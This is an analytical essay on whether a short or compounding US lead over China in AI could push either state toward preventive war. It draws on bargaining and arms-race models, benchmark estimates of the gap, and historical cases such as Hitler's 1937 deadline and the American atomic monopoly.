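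The lead in the 60-month column can still end in war, because it eventually has only seven months left. Powell's condition needs to hold only at some point during the lead, and with these numbers it holds once 28 months remain. The leader still wouldn't necessarily attack at that point. A war is worth 70 to it, or 0.7 a month, and the laggard would give up more than that each month to put off a war that would leave it with only 10. So the leader can accept these concessions and attack in the last month in which it is still strong enough to win. If both sides know exactly when a lead will end, making it longer only postpones the war.

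Governments seldom know the date on which a lead will end. If the lead has the same chance of ending every month, the leader has to weigh another month of concessions against the risk of losing its chance to attack. The threshold is then 0.226 for a lead with an average length of seven months, and 0.351 for one with an average length of 60. It stays the same over time, because a lead that has lasted four years is no more likely to end in the next month than a new one. A leader can keep waiting if it expects the lead to last more than 33 months on average, but will attack at once if it expects less. AI leads probably resemble this case more than the one with a fixed date, although a leader could also get warning that its rival is catching up, which would bring back the pressure to act before the lead ends.

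### When a lead is too short to use

Both conditions assume that the leader can fight with better odds while it is ahead. The lead therefore has to outlast conversion time, which here includes the time needed to put better AI to military use and to win the war. A government might have to adapt a new AI model to military work, test it, build hardware for it to control, and persuade officers to rely on it.

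If the lead is shorter than its conversion time, the laggard's chance of winning never falls, so the laggard has no decline to prevent and the leader has no temporary advantage to use. D is zero in practice, and since the right-hand side of both conditions is positive, neither state has a reason to attack. Huntington is right in this case, though his argument depends more on his point about slow production than on the idea of a fresh start.

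Shortening a lead can increase the risk of an attack. For a lead of known length, with costs of 10 each, the leader's threshold at the start falls from 0.381 to 0.208 as the usable part of the lead shrinks from 60 months to two, so an attack becomes more attractive. The motive disappears when no usable part remains. A policy that shortened the American lead from five years to one might therefore increase the risk if conversion took six months, but reduce it if conversion took two years.

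Conversion time varies by use. Copying a program that finds software vulnerabilities to many computers may take days, while building a fleet of autonomous submarines would take years even with an excellent design. A lead could be long enough for the first but far too short for the second, and the incentive to fight would then depend on how much the quick uses alone would change the odds of winning. Better AI may also shorten conversion by speeding up engineering and testing, so a lead length that was once harmless could become dangerous.

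A long conversion time also favors peace because the laggard may learn of its rival's better system well before that system changes the military balance. It can use the interval to copy the system, find a defense or negotiate. But it can also attack while the odds are still even, and if it expects the lead to outlast conversion, the first condition fully applies.

Whether the eight-month American lead that CAISI estimated is short in the sense that matters here depends on a figure that nobody has measured.

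### Temporary strength in civil wars and revolutions

Fearon (2004) used the idea that a brief advantage can be more dangerous than a lasting one to explain why governments and rebels often can't settle civil wars. In his model, a central government is usually strong but is sometimes weakened by a shock, such as an economic collapse, the end of foreign aid or the death of a dictator, which gives rebels a temporary advantage. The government would like to offer their region autonomy to avoid a long war, but the rebels refuse because they know the government can take the autonomy back once it recovers.

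The rebels are in the same position as a leader with a short lead. They are strong now but won't be for long, and they can secure what their strength could win them only by fighting. Fearon found that peace becomes impossible when the government expects to stay strong for long enough after it recovers, because the threat of another rebellion is then too distant to make it keep the deal. If the government were weak often or for long periods, it would have more reason to keep the deal because the rebels could punish it for breaking its promise.

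Fearon's data on 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 fit this account reasonably well. Wars between a regional minority and state-supported migrants from the majority group were among the longest, with an estimated median length of about 24 years, compared with two and a half years for wars that began as coups or popular revolutions. In the wars over migration, both sides know that the government will soon come under pressure from its own voters or supporters to break any autonomy agreement. But the data measure how long wars last, so they don't directly show that a shorter window makes rebels more likely to start one.

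In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson applied similar reasoning to revolutions. In their model, a rich elite governs and the poor have too much to lose by revolting in normal times, but less in a recession. The elite can respond by redistributing income, but the poor know that the recession will end and the redistribution may end with it. When temporary redistribution is not enough to prevent a revolt, the elite extends the vote. This gives the poor control over future taxes, which makes the promise of continued redistribution believable. Acemoglu and Robinson regard the extension of voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain as largely a response to the threat of unrest.

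The same thing happens in reverse after democratization. The poor would like to promise low taxes so that the rich don't attempt a coup, but during a recession the rich may not believe them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that very unequal societies can therefore go back and forth. Argentina adopted effective universal male suffrage in 1912, and had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite statistical studies finding that coups are more likely in recessions. This fits the theory, but recessions also make people angry, which could produce the same pattern without any commitment problem.

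The best direct evidence comes from a much milder kind of conflict. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo studied American fiscal conservatives who held power in a state legislature but were unlikely to keep it. They were significantly more likely than secure ones to propose a line-item veto, which would keep restraining spending after they lost control. According to Powell, the evidence for the mechanism is strongest in settings like this one, where it is easy to see how power can change hands suddenly. Lawmakers who protect a policy from their successors take far smaller risks than a government that starts a war, so the finding is stronger evidence that politicians reason this way than of how much they would risk as a result.

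In these domestic cases, an elite can extend the vote and so give others control over future decisions. Rival states such as the United States and China have no common legislature in which one could give the other a lasting share of power, so they would have to find some other way to make a promise outlast the lead.

### When both sides can arm

The argument so far has assumed that a state can affect the balance of power only by fighting before it changes. But a state that fears falling behind will usually try to build more weapons or better AI. Fearon (2011), in the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, modeled states that can arm as well as attack. In each period, two similar states each decide whether to build one unit of arms, see what the other has done, and then decide whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has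 at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms, and loses otherwise.

Both states keep building arms until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender, they stop at three units each, because a fourth would give one side an advantage of only four to three. They couldn't safely stop at two, because a third unit would give one side the 1.5 it needs. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, they can stop at one unit each. As the required advantage approaches one to one, the number of units they must build before stopping grows without limit.

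In this model, arming keeps the peace, and a state that fails to arm gets attacked. But if the states would have to build a lot of arms before they were safe, they may prefer to fight at the start and avoid the expense. Fearon's later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), describes a related effect, in which arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable to the state that pays for it. Both results fit Huntington's worry about the burden of a race in numbers.

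Fearon's results fit Huntington's optimism about new weapons less well. In the version of the model with three units each, a state that skips any of the first three rounds is certain to be attacked or coerced. Being one step behind matters much less later, when both states have large stocks. A new weapon that makes the old ones worthless takes both states back to the beginning. Huntington saw this as a second chance for the state that was behind, but in Fearon's model it also returns both to the stage when a small delay leads to attack or coercion. An AI breakthrough would probably not make existing armies and nuclear missiles worthless, so any return to the start would be partial. The danger would be greatest in areas such as cyberwarfare, if better AI did make older tools and defenses useless there.

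The unit of time in Fearon's model corresponds to what arms control specialists call breakout time, which is how long one state can build before the other notices and responds. Conversion time is a related measure of how long the leader needs to make its advantage usable. If the laggard sees the advantage coming and responds before conversion is complete, the advantage never becomes usable. A secret project can be dangerous even when its lead is small, because secrecy gives the leader more time before the laggard responds.

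Fearon's results change when the two states differ. If one builds faster, or wants conquest while the other only wants security, they may reach a point where neither can be sure whether its rival will build again. A state may then gamble on not building and lose. Peace is still by far the most likely outcome in the numerical examples with one expansionist state. That is mildly encouraging for the United States and China, but the examples assume that a state can match its rival by paying for another unit of arms, and a state that is behind in AI may not be able to catch up however much it spends.

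### What the model leaves out

The most doubtful assumption in the illustration is that a war settles the dispute permanently. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) raise the same objection to the standard theory, which attributes war to a state's inability to trust its rival's promises but usually doesn't explain how fighting solves that problem. They model a war as a series of battles, with chances to settle along the way.

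The length of the lead drops out of the laggard's decision because the leader's gains are assumed to be permanent. Suppose instead that they lasted only as long as the lead, and the two states then went back to sharing the prize equally. With a seven-month lead, the laggard would at most lose its half of the prize for seven months, a loss of about 3.4. It would not accept a loss of 10 from war to prevent that. With a 60-month lead, the loss could reach 22.6, and war might be worthwhile. So if the leader can't make its gains permanent, short leads do reassure the laggard, as Huntington thought. Much then depends on whether a temporarily superior AI power could disarm its rival, destroy its AI industry or impose some other change that the rival could not later undo.

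In the model, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. Doubling that cost from 10 to 20 was enough to stop both states from attacking, and a nuclear exchange could cost far more than a fifth of the value of what they dispute. But a large AI lead might reduce the cost of war for the leader, for example by helping it find and destroy missiles before the other side could launch them. If a war would still cost the laggard 20 but would cost a leader with superior AI nothing, the laggard's threshold falls from 0.407 back to 0.207, and it attacks. The high cost of war therefore protects both states only if they expect it to remain high during the lead.

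The thresholds also assume the best case for bargaining. They count a war as avoidable if any division could prevent it, including one in which the stronger side takes no more than it could have won by fighting. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes all the offers and gives its rival only just enough to keep it from fighting. With costs of 10 each, the laggard would then attack over a drop of less than one percentage point in its chance of winning. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but a laggard that expects the leader to take as much as it can has more to fear than the table suggests, even in the row with costs of 20.

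The model includes only one lead. Huntington describes repeated races, and a laggard that hopes to lead the next round has more reason to be patient. The model also leaves out sabotage and limited strikes, which cost less than a war but settle less. It also assumes that both states are certain about everything. If a laggard were unsure whether a dangerous lead would open, then with costs of 10 each, it would fight only if the chance were above 69 percent.

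This may help explain why two applications of the theory to AI differ in emphasis. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the risk of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They think such a war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the illustration, the laggard's threshold is slightly lower than the leader's, which favors the forum post's view. But the laggard has to act on a forecast that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, while a state that already has a monopoly on AGI knows what it would lose.

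## How long AI leads last and what could make one compound

Estimates made in 2026 put the American lead in AI at anywhere from almost nothing to about eight months. They differ partly because they use different tests, and partly because some give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Neither kind of figure shows whether the lead will fade or grow, which depends on how quickly the laggard can copy the leader's work and how much the leader's current models help it build the next ones.

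### Measuring a lead in months

Evaluators can measure the American lead over China by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how many months earlier the best American model was no better. Epoch AI does this with a single score that combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

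For 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the difference in their scores could be due to chance. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag rises to six months. By that stricter test, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, was five months behind. It scored 151.6, and the first American model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025.

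CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test task together, as one might for students and exam questions. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and the list included a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on that test, against 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three points of each other.

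CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December and, in cyberattack skills, one from February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the same skills and found that the lag had narrowed since 2025, when it was between six and ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

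| Evaluator | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |

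Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had almost closed, and Business Today (2026) quoted the index's figure of a 2.7 percent American lead in March. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

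These percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford's 2025 edition based its comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If the 2.7 percent comes from the same kind of rating, the American model led by about 40 points on a score of roughly 1,500, and voters would have preferred its answers about 56 percent of the time. On CAISI's similar scale, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

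The two kinds of test gave very different results for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding. A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The American models also produced the most serious kind of software exploit in about half of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced it in none. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 also doubted that Kimi K3 had caught up. Chinese models are probably close to American ones on what most users ask for, but further behind on hard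 tasks with many steps.

### What the measurements miss

American companies do not always release their best models. Epoch warns that it may understate the gap for this reason and because open models do worse on private benchmarks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. CAISI was able to test it, and it scored 57 percent on a benchmark for writing software exploits. The best publicly available model in the same comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 41 percent, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Testing only the public models would have missed almost half of the American lead on this benchmark.

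If American companies use a model internally for three months before selling it and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real lead is three months longer than the lead measured by release dates. The measured lead could also be too long. Anthropic believes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, outsiders may start to underestimate those models too.

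The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 3.9 times as long as a laggard seven months behind can. If progress became three times as fast for both sides, doubling every 1.2 months, the leader could handle tasks about 57 times as long with the same seven-month lead.

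Something like this may already have happened in cyber skills. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A typical lag of eight months at the old rate and one of five and a half months at the new rate both mean that the leader's models can complete tasks roughly twice as long. So the lag may have shrunk by almost a third while the gap in task length stayed about the same. But the revised rate covers the whole period since late 2024, so some of the apparent speedup may only reflect better measurement. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends, but it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

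A fourfold lead in the length of tasks an AI can complete does not necessarily mean a fourfold lead in military strength. A model that is slightly better at finding software flaws might find the one that matters, while a much better model might add little to an army that has not learned to use it. The leader's advantage also depends on how long it takes to turn better AI into military strength.

### How the laggard catches up

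Knowledge about AI spreads in several ways, much as Huntington expected of new weapons. Researchers publish many of their methods, and employees take others with them when they change jobs or return to their home country. Spies can steal the model itself, since it is a set of files. Even without a leak, a rival learns what is possible and which approaches are worth trying.

Catching up to a leading model also gets cheaper with time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. User prices are indirect evidence of this. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well on short cyber tasks five months later.

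The most disputed method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic also says that smugglers bring chips into China despite American export controls, and that Chinese companies rent computers in Southeast Asia that contain the restricted chips. In one case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

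Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and blaming theft also suits politicians who want tighter controls. European experience suggests that a company can stay fairly close to the frontier without theft. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) put European AI companies six to 12 months behind, although Europe hosted only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Chinese companies lag by a similar amount, and nobody has suggested that European companies depend on smuggled chips.

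The source of the laggard's progress still matters. In a December 2026 forum post, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that China produces with its own talent, data and chips from those it derives from the United States. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A laggard that mostly copies would soon run out of new things to copy, and could approach the leader without passing it. One that makes its own discoveries would keep advancing, even if it is the same number of months behind today.

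Copying may also become harder just when a lead matters most. A Chinese company can distill a model that Anthropic sells, but not one that Anthropic uses only for internal research. If companies keep their best models private for longer, rivals would rely more on theft and less on distillation to copy them.

### What the leader keeps

The leader starts each new generation of models with the chips, staff and data it already has, and with the revenue from its earlier models. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

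These advantages depart less from Huntington's picture than they seem to. Britain's shipyards and ironworks outlasted every type of ship they built, and a country with more chips has a similar advantage in each round of the AI race.

Unlike a battleship, though, AI can improve the process that produces it. Anthropic says that frontier models are increasingly doing AI research and will help build their own successors, but it does not say how much this has sped up its research. The leader also does not get all of the benefit. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies use American models to speed up their own research, and any research model the leader sells will help its customers abroad as well as its own staff. Research done by AI therefore adds to a lead mainly to the extent that the leader keeps better research models than it sells, or has more chips than its rivals to run them on.

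### When a gap grows

A simple rule can illustrate how these forces combine. Let G be the gap in ability, r the monthly rate at which being ahead widens it, and k the monthly rate at which the laggard closes it by catching up. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = (r − k)G.

Suppose the laggard closes 10 percent of the gap each month, so k = 0.10, and being ahead widens it by 4 percent, so r = 0.04. The gap then shrinks by about 6 percent a month and halves in about 12 months. If r rises to 0.15 because AI does more of the research, the gap doubles in about 14 months. These values are invented, and nobody has measured either rate. Huntington's theory amounts to assuming r is close to zero.

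By this rule, a gap either disappears or grows without limit, whereas the American lead has done neither since 2023. Adding a steady advantage c, such as more chips, makes the rule more realistic:

dG/dt = c + (r − k)G.

The gap now settles at c/(k − r) if r is smaller than k, and keeps growing if r is larger. Epoch AI's index puts closed models about eight points ahead of open ones. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so eight points is about seven months of progress. With k = 0.10 and r = 0.04, a steady advantage of c = 0.48 points a month would keep the gap at eight points. If r doubled to 0.08, the gap would grow toward 24 points, but it would take nearly three years to reach 16.

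The gap can therefore stay nearly constant for years while the conditions for a compounding lead develop. If the gap then slowly widens, that could mean either a larger steady advantage or the start of a runaway lead. A lagging foreign government would have trouble telling which, even though its decision to fight or wait depends on the answer.

### The intelligence explosion debate

In an intelligence explosion, r might far exceed k. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) among the work on such self-reinforcing progress. They call the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) possibly one of the two strongest opposing pieces.

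Both sides accept that better AI will speed up research to some degree, but they disagree about whether it can do so faster than research gets harder. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation doubles the company's research speed. If each generation also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second arrives after nine more months and the third after fewer than seven. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work, the second needs 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI makes research faster.

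In the fast case, a laggard could stay six months behind the leader on the same path and still trail by a growing number of generations, even if being ahead gave the leader no special benefit. The gap would be about half a generation after one year and more than two generations after three and a half years.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill made a case for explosive AI progress in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, and chip production. The software loop could start first and run fastest because it doesn't require new factories. It would also tend to concentrate power in one country or company, since a small group with enough chips could run it alone. An explosion that included chip production would involve many industries and countries, and a laggard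 with a strong manufacturing base, such as China, would have a better chance of keeping up.

Thorstad argues that the expected growth is extraordinary and the evidence for it is thin. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects that a single slow step could hold back the rest of the research, that physical limits will matter, and that large increases in computing power will continue to bring only modest gains in intelligence.

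The chip example can support either side. Progress continued for decades because companies hired more and more researchers. If AI models do the research, the number of researchers could grow as fast as companies can make copies and find chips to run them on, and progress in AI would itself drive that growth. The argument about slow steps is harder to answer. Automated researchers would still need to run experiments, and if a company had a million of them but no additional chips, most would have to wait for computing time. Anthropic cites the large amount of computing power needed to discover better algorithms as a reason to expect the United States to stay ahead. If Anthropic is right about that need, it is also a reason to doubt that software alone could improve explosively.

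In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of those who answered saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But expert opinion doesn't settle much, because expertise in building AI doesn't necessarily give special insight into how quickly an economy can use it. Skeptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

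Recent trends are also ambiguous. Epoch's index rose more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for other models, but the rise since September 2024 has been linear, which does not look like an explosion. The time horizons METR measures are growing exponentially, with a short doubling time. A one-time gain from a new training method would at first look much like the start of a self-reinforcing process.

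### Whether the United States could lock in a lead

Anthropic's May 2026 essay claimed that it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the American government acted quickly. The government would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to foreign data centers, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and restrict distillation. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

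A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months for the lead is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. If chips were the only difference between them, and the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every five months, China could match an American model about 17 months later. Leads of 12 and 24 months correspond to halving times of about three and a half and seven months. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for 2012 to 2023, and progress has probably been faster since then.

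The same calculation makes it less clear that the lead would grow, because its length stays constant as long as the ratio of computing power does. Doubling the American advantage in chips would add only one more halving time, or three and a half to seven months. Anthropic's argument for a lead that grows without limit is that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and that AI researchers will speed up this loop. In the rule above, the policies Anthropic recommends would mainly lower k and raise c. They would make a compounding lead more likely, but r would still have to outweigh whatever catching up the laggard could do without American chips and models.

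## Why a leader might strike before its advantage fades

A state with a short lead knows that its best weapons will soon be worth less. In the bargaining model, such a state had more reason to fight than one with a long lead. Huntington paid less attention to the leading state than to the state behind it, which he expected obsolescence to calm. Hitler's government in 1937 and the American government after 1945 both believed that their advantage would not last, but only Hitler's went to war.

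### Hitler's deadline

On November 5, 1937, Hitler told his war minister, his foreign minister and the heads of the three armed services that Germany would have to use force to gain more land. His military adjutant wrote up the meeting five days later in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937). According to this summary, Hitler meant to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because he expected the rest of the world to have rearmed by then and Germany's position to get worse afterward. He said that German weapons were modern but that further delay brought "the danger of their obsolescence," and that Germany could not keep its "special weapons" secret forever.

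In Huntington's theory, obsolescence and the spread of military secrets help keep the peace, but Hitler saw both as reasons to hurry. A state that rearms first has the newest weapons for a few years and then the oldest, while rivals that start later can build better ones. This gives the laggard hope of catching up, but it also gives the leader a reason to strike while it is still ahead.

Obsolescence was only one of Hitler's reasons for going to war soon. He also expected a food crisis, a shortage of trained reserves and a fall in living standards, and he worried that he and the other Nazi leaders were getting old. He was ready to attack Czechoslovakia as early as 1938 if civil strife or a war with another country tied down the French army. He wanted war for a different reason, which was to take land for a German population that he put at more than 85 million. The state of the arms race affected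 only when he would try to take it.

Hitler's advantage was mainly that Germany had prepared earlier, and Germany was not ahead in everything. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army commander, Werner von Fritsch, objected that France could fight Italy and still put a stronger force than Germany's on the Franco-German border.

Historians disagree about how much the document reveals of Hitler's plans. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, point out that the armed services had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was putting rearmament far behind schedule. Hitler may therefore have been telling impatient commanders what they wanted to hear. In 1961 the British historian A. J. P. Taylor dismissed most of the speech as daydreaming and treated the meeting as a maneuver in domestic politics. Events also departed from the plan. Hitler annexed Austria in March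 1938 although France was in neither a civil war nor a foreign war, and he was at war with Britain and France at least four years before the deadline.

These are good reasons not to read the document as a timetable, but they are weaker grounds for dismissing its reasoning. Hitler used that reasoning again in August 1939, when he told his generals that the German economy could hold out for only a few more years. The historian Adam Tooze argued in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler had reason to think Germany would fall further behind in the arms race if he waited. The German case is therefore fairly good evidence that a fading advantage can bring forward a war that a government already wants, but it is little evidence of how a government that doesn't want war would act.

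### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a much clearer lead after 1945, and some Americans wanted to use it. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Calls for an attack grew louder after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned the idea. The Air Force then suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the government on nuclear weapons, also favored an early attack.

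The American figures below are declassified US government totals. The Soviet figures are estimates by the nuclear weapons analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

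The United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. In 1948 a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. A military committee reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The monopoly lasted four years, and the United States needed at least that long to turn it into an arsenal that might have won a war.

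Whether the American nuclear lead grew or shrank after 1949 depends on the measure. The United States had about 60 times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1950 and 11 times as many in 1954, but its margin grew from about 300 warheads to more than 1,500. American officials worried most about a third measure, the damage the Soviet Union could do, which rose every year no matter what the United States built.

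The U.S. government weighed the case for war in the spring of 1950, in a secret review of national strategy. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the drafting. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous fall. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68* (1950), predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, an estimate that turned out to be somewhat too high. One of the four courses of action it considered was to start a war soon. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already in effect at war with the free world.

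NSC 68 rejected preventive war on military and moral grounds. It argued that bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Many people in the United States and allied countries would also find a surprise attack repugnant, which would make it hard to build a stable international order afterward. The review did allow for preemption, meaning a first strike when a Soviet attack was clearly on its way.

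NSC 68 recommended a rapid military buildup instead of preventive war. President Truman approved the policy in September 1950, after the Korean War began. Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* puts the military budget request at less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 and more than $60 billion in 1951. A leader that fears being overtaken can thus try to build up its own strength faster, if it has the money. The United States had the money, whereas Hitler's rearmament was already short of steel.

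The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in a 1988 article that American officials saw their nuclear superiority as a "wasting asset," and that this view affected much more than the debate over a surprise attack. In his account, the United States avoided escalating the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51 because its buildup had barely begun, and became more willing to take risks once the new weapons arrived. Trachtenberg also thinks scholars have often underestimated the appeal of preventive war during the Cold War. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, two of his reviewers, Betts and Dülffer, found him a bit too enthusiastic on this point.

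American leaders discussed preventive war at the highest level. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state, in a private memorandum, whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this went against American principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. By early 1955 official policy had ruled out preventive war.

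*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* attributes American restraint during its nuclear monopoly to ethical, political and normative constraints. This is only part of the explanation, since military doubts were just as prominent in 1950 and would have been enough on their own. The 1954 decision is better evidence for this view because the United States could have done far more damage by then, but Soviet bombs could also have reached American allies. Only its principles and its doubts about what to do with a victory would restrain an AI leader that expected to win quickly and suffer little in return. The United States was never in that position, so its restraint is not conclusive evidence of how such a leader would behave.

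### How often states use their windows

Lebow concluded in 1984 that states seldom use a temporary military advantage to start a war. In 1905, for example, France could expect little help from its main ally, Russia, which had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, but Germany did not attack. It went to war in 1914, when Russia and France were both much stronger.

Fear of decline may matter more than a favorable balance, which would help explain why Germany went to war in 1914 and not in 1905. In 1905 German leaders had no particular reason to think their position was about to collapse. By 1914 Russia had begun a large military program that it planned to finish in 1917. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before its enemies were ready. On this view, an AI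 leader that saw its rival gaining quickly, as Germany did in 1914, would have more reason to strike than one whose advantage was large and secure.

In his 1999 book *Causes of War*, Van Evera answered skeptics by arguing that windows also do harm indirectly. A state that expects to decline may take greater risks in a crisis without ever deciding to attack, and the commitment problem gives it less reason to negotiate. A count of deliberate preventive wars would miss both effects. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any war that grew out of a crisis could count as evidence for it.

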